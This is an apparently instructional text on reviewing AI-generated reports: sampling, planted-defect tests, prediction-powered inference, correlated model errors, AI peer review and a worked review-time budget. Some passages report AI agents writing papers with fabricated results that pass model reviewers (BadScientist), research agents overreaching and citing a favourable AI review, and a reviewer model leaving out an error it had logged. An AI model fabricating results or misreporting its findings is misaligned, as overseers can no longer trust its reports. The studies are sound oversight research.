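### Why generated work strains the method

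Dodge and Romig wanted each batch to contain only items made under the same essential conditions, such as a day's output from one production line. A generated report rarely meets that requirement. It may contain copied facts, calculations and forecasts from several sessions, and the generator may be much better at one of these than another.

A reviewer can estimate a report's overall error rate from a random sample of the whole report, however unevenly the errors are spread. But the estimate may not hold for later work, because the mix of tasks can change. Suppose a model gets 1% of routine summaries and 10% of calculations wrong. If 90% of the items it produces are summaries and the rest are calculations, 1.9% of its output is wrong. If the split later becomes even, the error rate rises to 5.5% although the model hasn't changed, and a reviewer relying on the earlier sample would miss the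 increase.

A new model or prompt invalidates earlier results in the same way. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of clothes. To measure its errors on pictures rotated by 20 degrees, the researchers needed some labelled rotated pictures. No number of labelled upright pictures was enough, under their assumptions about how much upright and rotated pictures could differ. A review team therefore learns more about the new output from a few checks after each change than from a large sample taken before it. Developers can update a model without telling its users, so the team should also take small samples at regular intervals.

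Errors in generated work also cluster. If the generator misreads one table, every claim based on that table may be wrong. Suppose a report has 20 sections of 20 claims each, and all the claims in one section are wrong. A reviewer who draws 60 claims at random from the whole report has a 3.6% chance of missing every wrong one. A reviewer who picks three sections at random and checks every claim in them also does 60 checks, but has an 85% chance of missing the bad section.

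Clustering matters for conclusions about a generator too. Claims from the same report resemble one another, so 60 claims from three reports contain less information about future reports than 60 claims from 60 reports. A standard approximation is:

effective number of checks = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of claims checked from each report and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same report. With 20 claims from each of three reports and a correlation of 0.2, the 60 checks give about as much information as 12 independent checks.

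Ignoring clustering can make results look far more certain than they are. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) estimated quantities from television news by combining human labels with the output of a face-recognition program. The usual 95% intervals, which treat the images as independent, contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Intervals that accounted for clustering could reach the full 95%. They also note that labeling several items from one cluster may cost less than starting on a new one, so the most spread-out sample isn't always the most cost-effective.

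Generators also make it easy to try again. If a submitter sends ten versions, each with 5% of its claims wrong, and the reviewer checks 60 claims in each and passes it only if none are wrong, there is about a 38% chance that at least one version will pass. Dodge and Romig's inspectors avoided this by checking every item in a batch that failed. A reviewer can do the same, or limit the number of resubmissions.

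### Sampling by consequence

With a simple random sample, the reviewer is as likely to check a minor date as the figure the decision depends on. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item where they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample only from the rest. They may divide the rest into groups of similar items, or *strata*, and sample each separately.

Suppose that 20 of the 400 claims are critical to the decision and that two of these are wrong. The reviewer has time for 60 checks and catches every defect in a claim they check:

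| | 60 claims drawn from all 400 | All 20 critical claims and 40 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing both wrong critical claims | 72% | 0% |
| Upper bound for the other 380 claims, if the checked ones are all right | About 5% | 7.2% |

The reviewer checks all of the most critical claims and only a sample of the rest, accepting less certainty about the claims that matter less. The best way to identify the critical claims is to ask which ones would change the decision if they were wrong. A claim isn't critical just because it is placed prominently or worded emphatically.

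Choosing passages that look rough is worse than choosing at random, because generated text reads about as smoothly where it is wrong as where it is right. The reviewer also can't apply the formula to passages picked by eye, because they give no basis for estimating errors in the rest.

A model's stated confidence may be a slightly better guide, but it can't replace a random sample. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items that a model had extracted from clinical-trial documents with the least confidence, and agreed with it on 35. They also reviewed a random 24 of the other items and agreed with all of them. The team concluded that the method was about as accurate as fully manual work. However, finding no disagreements in 24 checks rules out only error rates above about 12%. If the model's confidence were unrelated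 to its accuracy, there would still be about a 9% chance that all five disagreements fell in the low-confidence group.

Stratifying also helps when the important cases are rare. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) used a model to screen 8,482 sources for a literature review and compared its votes with the researchers' own on a random sample of 368. The votes matched for 96% of the sample, but the model had voted to include only 11 of those sources. Even if all 11 votes were right, up to 24% of the model's votes to include across all the sources could be wrong. The team could have learned more by sampling the votes to include separately.

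If a reviewer samples some groups more heavily than others, the overall estimate has to correct for the difference. *ES-Trace* (2026), which compares a model's assessments with human ones, weights each item by the inverse of the fraction sampled from its group. Suppose a reviewer checks 30 of 100 technical claims and finds six wrong, then checks 10 of 280 background claims and finds none wrong. Each sampled technical claim represents about 3.3 technical claims, so the weighted estimate is 20 wrong claims. Pooling the two samples without weights would give an error rate of 6 in 40, or 57 wrong claims among the 380, because the reviewer checked a much larger share of the technical claims. But 10 checks are too few to show that the background claims are sound.

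### Planting defects to measure the detection rate

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect, but the PCAOB's standard warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. A larger sample doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

A team can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting defects. A colleague makes some claims false in a copy of the report, keeps a list of them, and gives the copy to a reviewer who doesn't know which claims were changed. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted defects, the estimated detection rate is 70%. At that rate, a report with 400 claims could still contain about 28 wrong ones after 60 clean checks. Missed defects also weaken acceptance sampling, so if a batch passes only when 60 checks find no defects, one with 5% defects passes 12% of the time at this detection rate, compared with 4.6% if the reviewer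 catches every defect.

Planting twenty defects gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a reviewer finds 14, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%, which puts the upper bound on the defect rate between 5.5% and 11%. The *BMJ* reviewers described earlier caught about a third of the errors planted in papers. At that detection rate, 60 clean checks would be compatible with a defect rate of almost 15%. But they were reading whole papers, and someone who compares one claim with one source should do better.

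The planted defects also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose ten of the 20 were invented references, and the reviewer found them all. The other ten were real sources that didn't support the claim, and the reviewer found four. The average is still 70%, but if the generator mostly makes the second kind of mistake, the relevant rate is 40% and the bound is about 12%. It is therefore better to record a separate rate for each kind of defect. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual, so planting a few defects in ordinary work over several months gives a more realistic figure. The colleague must remove them all before anyone uses the report.

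### Combining human checks with a model's judgments

Another way to learn more from a small sample is to have a model judge every claim, and use the human checks to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general form of this, which they call *Prediction-powered inference*, in *Science*, in 2023. To estimate an error rate, the calculation is:

corrected rate = model's rate on the unchecked claims + (people's rate − model's rate on the checked claims)

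Suppose a company has 2,000 claims from generated reports. People check 200 at random and find 30 wrong, or 15%. A model checks the same 200 and flags 20 as wrong, or 10%, missing 12 errors and flagging two correct claims. It flags 9% of the other 1,800. Because its rate on the sample was five points too low, the corrected estimate of the error rate is 9% + 5%, or 14%.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
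|---|---|---|
| Model's judgments alone | 9% | ±1.3 points |
| Human checks alone | 15% | ±4.9 points |
| Both combined | 14% | ±3.8 points |

The model alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but its estimate is probably much too low. Combining the model's judgments with the human checks gives about the same precision as 330 human checks alone. The method works because people have to estimate only how far the model is off, and if the model is reasonably good, that varies less from claim to claim than the errors themselves.

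Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the resulting intervals are valid no matter which model makes the predictions. A poor model only makes them wider. In their tests on scientific data, intervals computed by treating the predictions as true always missed the right answer. The saving in human work varied. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images instead of 449. In a study of gene expression, they needed 764 measurements instead of 900.

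How much a model helps depends on how closely its judgments track those of people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula for the number of human checks that the combined data are worth:

effective checks = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human checks, *N* is the total number of items, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and model judgments. Arawjo recommends using a model only if ρ² is at least 0.4, a level that in simulations made the human sample as informative as one about one and a half times its size. Below about 0.2, using a model adds too little to justify the effort. He also advises at least 30 human checks for each system or condition in a comparison, and his software gives no results for fewer than 15.

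In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human reviews a planned study needs for a given precision. If the model's ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings (ρ² = 0.7), 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as precise as 200 human reviews. Adding more model ratings could never reduce the number of human reviews below 60, because people still have to measure the part of their judgment that the model can't predict. Kim also shows that assigning more human reviews to topics where the model is less reliable reduces the number needed by up to 13%, but by only about 2% if the model's reliability differs moderately between topics. Her formulas need an estimate of ρ² from earlier data, and if that estimate is too high, the study will have too few human reviews.

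Using an AI judge saves the least human labeling on work from the newest models, where reviewers would most like help. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, for right-or-wrong judgments, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

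Many teams instead show that a model usually agrees with people and then rely on it alone. Dorner and colleagues note that a model judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still misestimate the overall rate by ten percentage points in either direction if its errors all go the same way. Arawjo simulated biased judges in comparisons where there was no real difference. With yes-or-no ratings and a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect, the judge could still produce a false finding about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, the risk was often highest when agreement was high, probably because a consistent judge has less random noise to obscure its bias.

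Prediction-powered inference requires the team to choose the human-checked items at random and not use the same ones to improve the judge. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulates such reuse with 200 labels. Intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 87% of the time when the researchers fitted the predictor to the same labels without a correction. Most methods also assume that the team fixes its sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A reviewer who keeps changing what to check in response to earlier results therefore needs one of the newer variants. These variants can fail when defects are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports intervals that missed the truth far too often in a dataset of rare events with few labels.

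The correction also assumes that human judgments are correct. Two people scored 80 of the items in *ES-Trace* and gave exactly the same score 79% of the time. If each item has a single right answer, at least one of them was wrong on the rest. In the example of the 2,000 claims, if the human checkers caught only 70% of the errors and flagged no correct claims, the true error rate would be about 20%, not 14%.

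### When sampling is the wrong check

Sampling works when the reviewer can tolerate a few defects. But a proof with one false step may prove nothing, and one security hole can be enough for an attacker. If one of 200 steps in a proof is wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it, and would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it. It then makes more sense to check everything or use a method that covers the whole object, like a formal proof. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not be suitable for features a product can't work without.

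Very low error rates are also hard to confirm by sampling. To show that fewer than one item in 1,000 is defective, a reviewer needs to check about 3,000 items and find no defects. If the population is smaller than that, the reviewer will have to check most of it anyway.

Sampling the claims in a report can't reveal omissions. The PCAOB's standard suggests that an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should sample the shipping documents, not the recorded sales. Likewise, a reviewer who suspects that a summary of customer complaints leaves some out should sample the original complaints and look for each one in the summary.

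Some defects are visible only in the work as a whole. All 400 claims in a report can be true even though the recommendation doesn't follow from them, or the report answers a question the client didn't ask. Checking claims individually won't find these defects, so someone has to read the whole argument.

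## Judging what mechanical checks cannot settle

Suppose a company offers a 20% discount to subscribers who start to cancel, and an AI-generated report assesses whether the offer works. Of 1,000 subscribers who got the offer, 400 accepted it. Six months later, 70% of those who accepted were still subscribers, compared with 10% of those who refused. The report concludes that the discount raises retention by 60 percentage points and recommends keeping it. Its figures match the company's records, and its code runs correctly.

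The conclusion doesn't follow, because people who accept a discount on a service mostly still want the service. A better comparison is between all 1,000 subscribers and those who started to cancel before the offer existed. Suppose 30% of those earlier subscribers were still there after six months. With the offer, 280 of the people who accepted and 60 of those who refused stayed, or 34% in total. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the discount raised retention by about four percentage points.

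The report may also answer the wrong question. The offer keeps more subscribers but brings in less money. Without it, 300 subscribers would have stayed at £50 a month, paying £15,000 in total. With it, 340 stay but pay £14,200, because 280 of them pay only £40.

Besides the argument and the question, a reviewer has to judge whether something essential is missing and whether the result matters.

### Good engineering and rejected research

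Competent work can fail on several of these points, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to tell when new data differ too much from the examples that a model for tabular data has learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would.

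The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty cloud machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. People only fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce them. The papers would presumably have passed many of the earlier checks on numbers and logs, but the original authors scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject".

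David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the traits studied looked hand-picked. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected to its main argument. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent may have run every test correctly, but the failure of a few signals is little evidence about the ones it didn't try. Both graders also complained of dense writing, so these are not cases of polish hiding weak work.

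The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the studies, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. A reviewer who sees a long list of caveats could therefore ask which problems the author could have fixed.

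Two papers from one field can't show how often this happens. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders disclose that they already thought runaway AI self-improvement unlikely. The original authors had spent months on their research. The agents had to deliver a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have encouraged the overreaching conclusion.

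Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software. They saw many of the same weaknesses, though this agent found a real dataset. That makes it less likely that a single model or agent software caused the failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

### Reading for the argument

An expert reviewer can judge a text more independently by doing some of the thinking before reading it. For the discount report, she could write down that she needs a comparison between similar subscribers with and without the offer, and guess at an effect of a few points. The reported 60 points would then stand out. She might reject a correct result because it surprises her, so she should treat a mismatch as a reason to look closer.

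The graders of the two AI papers had spent months answering the same questions, so they had in effect done this already. Their objections were specific and concerned central parts of the work. But Kirgis and colleagues had no second group of experts who were new to the questions, so their study can't show how much the graders' preparation helped.

The reviewer can also reduce the text to its premises and conclusion in her own words. In the discount report, the premises are that 70% of those who accepted the offer stayed and 10% of those who refused it stayed. The conclusion is that the offer caused the difference. This short version makes it clear that the report lacks a necessary premise, which is that the two groups would have stayed equally often without the offer. Reviewers should do this themselves, because a model's summary may hide the gap.

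The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in public, uses a related format. Its evaluators identify and assess a paper's key claims, rate the paper on set criteria with a range of uncertainty, and make predictions. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) sets out a plan to compare these evaluations with GPT-5 Pro's. The comparison would show how closely the model matches the experts, but not whether the format makes the experts more accurate.

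A reviewer can also name the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, then look for it. If earlier subscribers stayed just as often without a discount, the case for the discount would fail, so the reviewer asks for their records. A single working signal would have disproved the agent's claim that none could exist, so the reviewer might ask how hard the agent had searched. If the reviewer can't think of any result that would count against a conclusion, the conclusion may be too vague to act on.

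Finally, the reviewer can redo the step the decision depends on. Recomputing the report's subtraction would give 60 points again, so she has to choose the right comparison herself and work out the 34% and the 30%. This takes longer than the other methods and may require data that the submitter didn't use.

Some experimental evidence supports redoing calculations, which is a narrower task than choosing a better comparison. The evidence comes from AI reviewers, not people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent papers and asked AI systems to review them. In astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical ones when it worked as an agent that could run code. In machine-learning papers, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

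A team that adopts any of these methods can measure how well its reviewers do with them by planting flawed arguments as well as false facts in the work they review. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test for models that pairs a real proposal for an experiment with a version containing a deliberate flaw, and has the model compare the two. The same pairs would also work for testing human reviewers.

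### When two runs agree

If no expert is available, a reviewer may run the generator again or ask another model, and trust the answer if the two answers match. A match is weaker evidence if both runs or both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two runs are each wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong run picks one of ten wrong answers at random. If their errors are independent, both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both give the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.4% of the time. In general:

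chance of being right when they agree = both right ÷ (both right + both wrong with the same answer)

Here that is 64 ÷ 64.4, or 99.4%. If the two runs always make the same errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, which is no better than a single run. Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes:

| How the errors are related | Both right | Same wrong answer | Right when they agree |
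|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread over ten wrong answers | 64% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Independent, but when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, with the same answer in 60% of those cases | 72% | 7.2% | 90.9% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Frequent agreement between models can be a warning that they share errors. If two models are each right on 80% of questions but agree on 90%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. A reviewer who knows the models' approximate accuracy can therefore roughly estimate how many errors they share.

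Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Asking a second leading model may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

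*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer. Some of these agreements may come from errors in the answer key, and a tempting wrong option would mislead people too. Multiple-choice questions probably also produce more matching errors than open ones, because they offer so few wrong answers.

Voting among many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model to believe.

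### What model reviewers find

Pooling works better when models look for defects, because a person can check each reported defect and discard the false ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. Rerunning the same model three times turned up no further errors, so adding a second model helps more than running the first one again. But the systems tended to miss the same errors. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500, but they missed seven of the 100.

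Pooling also produces a lot to read. The best system made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and the 11 systems made over 3,600 in total. A model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were correct. He only spot-checked the planted errors themselves.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 systems. One was their own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and has to open cited papers before judging how authors use them. Four of the results on astrophysics show how much the instructions and required steps matter:

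| Share of planted errors found | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same tools in both rows. With only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the paper and replied without running any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts but never retrieved a cited paper. A reviewer who wants a model to check something should therefore make the check a required step and look in the log to see whether the model did it.

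On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most errors (81%), and Skepthical's advantage on citations disappeared. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that models have already learned enough of that literature to detect many false descriptions of it. Reviewers probably gain more from making the model open the sources in fields that its training covered less well.

In this test, under 10% of most systems' criticisms of untouched copies of the papers were clearly false. Mathematics was the exception, with 30% of the leading systems' criticisms false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. These false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates because software and other models judged most of the criticisms, and the only human check covered just detection in a single paper.

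*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for model reviewers. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. The models also inspected the papers' code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long.

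The models may have scored higher partly because of how they presented their criticisms. They had to give a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the human reviewers wrote ordinary prose, so the AI criticisms may have looked better supported. The models were also limited to five criticisms per paper, while people made 8.8 on average. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the models, but it could equally have helped them by making them leave out their weaker points.

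### Where model reviewers go wrong

The scientists also found that the models made more false criticisms. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewers. The most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that physicists at CERN ordinarily keep within their collaboration. In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised an air pollution study for not correcting for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

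Models also miss real omissions. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A reviewer should therefore check any claim that something is missing, and shouldn't assume that the model has found every omission.

Errors of reasoning seem harder for models to catch than wrong numbers. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. In some other cases, it noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. This system ran on a small model, and the strongest commercial models might do better, so the type of error may not be the only reason its rate is lower than the 70% to 80% found by Zubeldia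 and colleagues.

Letting models decide what to accept is also risky. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote papers with invented results, without running any experiments, and three OpenAI models reviewed them. The researchers set a pass mark to match a real conference's 32% acceptance rate as closely as possible. Between 32% and 67% of the papers passed, depending on how the agent presented its fabrications. With a slightly lower pass mark, up to 82% passed.

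The models' scores often contradicted their comments. When one of them, o4-mini, raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still gave a passing score at least half the time. The researchers then told the models to look for fabrication while reviewing a mix of real and invented papers. The share of papers flagged for integrity concerns rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed also rose, from 28% to 44%. A reviewer who uses such a model should read its concerns and ignore its score.

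These were 2025 models that saw only the text and could not search the literature or run code. The papers were not also given to human referees, who might have accepted many too, since they seldom see the data. Every fabricated paper used some form of persuasive presentation, so Jiang and colleagues can't say how many would have passed without it. A team can test how much presentation changes the scores from its own model reviewer by giving the reviewer two versions of the same work, one longer or more polished than the other.

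Models may also respond to who wrote the work. Reinstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models rated economics papers more favourably when the named authors were at elite institutions, but mark their summary of it as still needing a check. Removing names before submitting work to a model takes almost no effort.

A model is a particularly poor judge of another model that shares its errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model marked other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. So a reviewer should at least avoid checking work with the model that produced it or a closely related one.

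### Adding a model without losing a human reader

Several reviewers are useful partly because they notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human reviewer with a model hardly changed the overlap. But a panel made up only of models would miss many of the points that people raise. Three models together discussed most of the same parts of the papers as human reviewers did, but raised only 46% of their specific points.

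Something like this may already be happening at conferences. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which examines reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that AI reviewers are less diverse than human ones. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the lists of problems raised in two reviews of the same ICLR paper and measured how much of the shorter list also appeared in the other. The average share rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, while the average number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.1 to 5.5.

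In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the change. He used models to extract and match the criticisms, and he discloses that models also wrote the paper's code and text. To test whether similar wording alone could explain the result, he had a model rewrite older human reviews, which raised their measured overlap by less than one point.

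In software, adding AI reviewers seems to save time without improving the review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects and found that using AI agents was associated with faster decisions in many of the projects, but not with better review quality. The agents may not have caused the faster decisions, because projects may use them more on changes that are easy to decide.

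The evidence supports adding one model to the human reviewers rather than replacing them with several models. Each human reviewer should read the work and write down her own concerns before she opens the model's list, so that the list doesn't steer her towards the same points. She can then check each item on the list against the work to find errors she missed.

She also has to decide which criticisms matter, and models do this badly. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process. But they mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. A model reviewing the discount report might list 20 faults,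 including an unlabelled chart and the lack of a comparison with earlier subscribers. The company could fix the chart and still make the wrong decision, so the reviewer should first send the report back for the missing comparison.

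## Dividing limited review time: a worked example

A manager has four hours to review an AI-generated report before her company decides whether to change its main supplier. The report analyses two years of orders with a script and cites 40 sources. She can't do every check described so far, so she has to decide which ones are worth her time. To do that, she can estimate how much each check would save:

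value of a check = chance of a consequential defect × detection rate × loss avoided − cost of the check

The chance refers to defects of the kind the check looks for. The loss avoided is what such a defect would cost if nobody noticed it until after the decision, less the cost of fixing it now. Both the loss and the cost of the check are in hours of staff time, so that she can compare them. All of these inputs are invented:

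| Check | Cost | Chance of a defect | Detection rate | Loss avoided | Gross benefit | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the script | 0.5 hours | 15% | 80% | 20 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.8 |
| Look up every reference | 0.5 hours | 10% | 95% | 10 hours | 0.95 hours | 1.9 |
| Read ten central sources | 1.5 hours | 20% | 70% | 20 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.87 |
| Read the whole report closely | 3 hours | 30% | 30% | 20 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.6 |

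Rerunning the script includes checking which rows of data go into it. The close read is for omissions and gaps in the argument, which the other checks would miss. Its detection rate is low because people easily overlook things in long texts. In the user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when reading a detailed record of an AI agent's steps.

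### Which checks to do first

The manager should rerun the script first because that check saves the most time per hour spent on it. She should then look up the references and read the ten central sources. These three checks take 2.5 hours and save 6.15, for a net gain of 3.65 hours. The close read checks for the most likely kind of defect, but it takes three hours and saves only 1.8, so on these numbers she should skip it.

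Ranking by benefit per hour can go wrong when time is short. If she had only two hours and followed the ranking, she would rerun the script and look up the references, which would save 3.35 hours and leave an hour unused. Rerunning the script and reading the ten sources would take the full two hours and save 5.2 hours.

She may also want to find serious defects early, because she can then send the report back without doing the remaining checks. Rerunning the script has a 12% chance of exposing a defect (15% × 80%), or 24 percentage points per hour. The rate is 19 points for the lookup, 9 for the ten sources and 3 for the close read, so the order stays the same. If she stops as soon as a check finds a defect, the first three checks take about 2.1 hours on average instead of 2.5.

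### When two checks look for the same defects

Suppose the manager reruns the script and finds nothing wrong. The chance of a calculation defect falls from 15% to about 3.4%, because the check would probably have exposed one. If a colleague then spends half an hour on a separate calculation that also has an 80% chance of catching a defect, this second check saves only about 0.55 hours. That figure assumes the colleague is as likely to catch an error the manager missed as any other error. If both rely on the same faulty column of data, the colleague will miss the error too and the second check will save no time.

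The lookup and the reading also overlap, because anyone who reads the ten central sources will notice if one of them doesn't exist. Suppose those ten account for half the risk from invented references. If she reads them first, there is only a 5% chance that a defect remains for the lookup to find, and the lookup saves slightly less than the half hour it takes. It still makes sense to do the lookup first, since an invented reference may be reason enough to return the report before she spends 1.5 hours reading.

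### When an input changes

If reading the ten sources caught 75% of the relevant defects instead of 70%, its benefit would rise to 2.0 per hour, moving it ahead of the lookup. The change in order hardly matters when she has time for both. Rerunning the script stays first unless the chance of a calculation defect falls below about 6%. The close read would be worth the time if it caught more than half of the defects in the argument, but it would have to catch about 93% of them to move out of last place.

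### When to stop

The manager should stop when no remaining check would save more time than it takes. In the example, she reaches that point with 1.5 hours left.

She might wonder whether to spend part of that time on a shorter read. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect within *t* hours is:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−*t*/*κ*)

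Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If a reviewer finds 30% of defects in three hours of reading, *κ* is about 8.4 hours. The reviewer finds 11% of them in the first hour, which saves about 40 minutes, so even one hour of ordinary reading takes more time than it saves.

Reading only the pages that lead to the recommendation may work better. If an hour spent on those pages catches 20% of the consequential gaps in the argument, it saves 1.2 hours. The manager then has half an hour left to write down what she checked and what she didn't.

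If all these checks find nothing, the chance that the report has at least one consequential defect falls from 57% to 33%, assuming the four kinds of defect are independent. Most of the remaining risk is in the argument, where her checking was least effective. The expected loss from accepting the report is then about seven hours, so she should accept it if it is worth more than that to the company.

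If she finds a defect that would change the decision, she should usually finish the check she is on and send the report back before starting another, since she may have to repeat the other checks on the corrected version anyway. But if she sends the report back at the first wrong figure, she may have to do so several times.

### A draft and a signed contract

Her estimates depend on what happens if she is wrong. If the report is a draft for discussion and someone will check the final version, an error might cost a tenth as much. If the company is about to sign a five-year contract that it can't cancel, an error might cost ten times as much:

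| Check | Cost | Saves on a draft | Saves in the original example | Saves on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the script | 0.5 hours | 0.24 hours | 2.4 hours | 24 hours |
| Look up every reference | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.95 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Read ten central sources | 1.5 hours | 0.28 hours | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Read the whole report closely | 3 hours | 0.18 hours | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |

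The order is the same in all three cases because every loss changes by the same factor. None of the checks is worth its time on the draft, but all of them are on the contract. Together they take 5.5 hours, so the manager should ask for another hour and a half before the company signs. For the draft, the calculation holds only if someone checks the final version.

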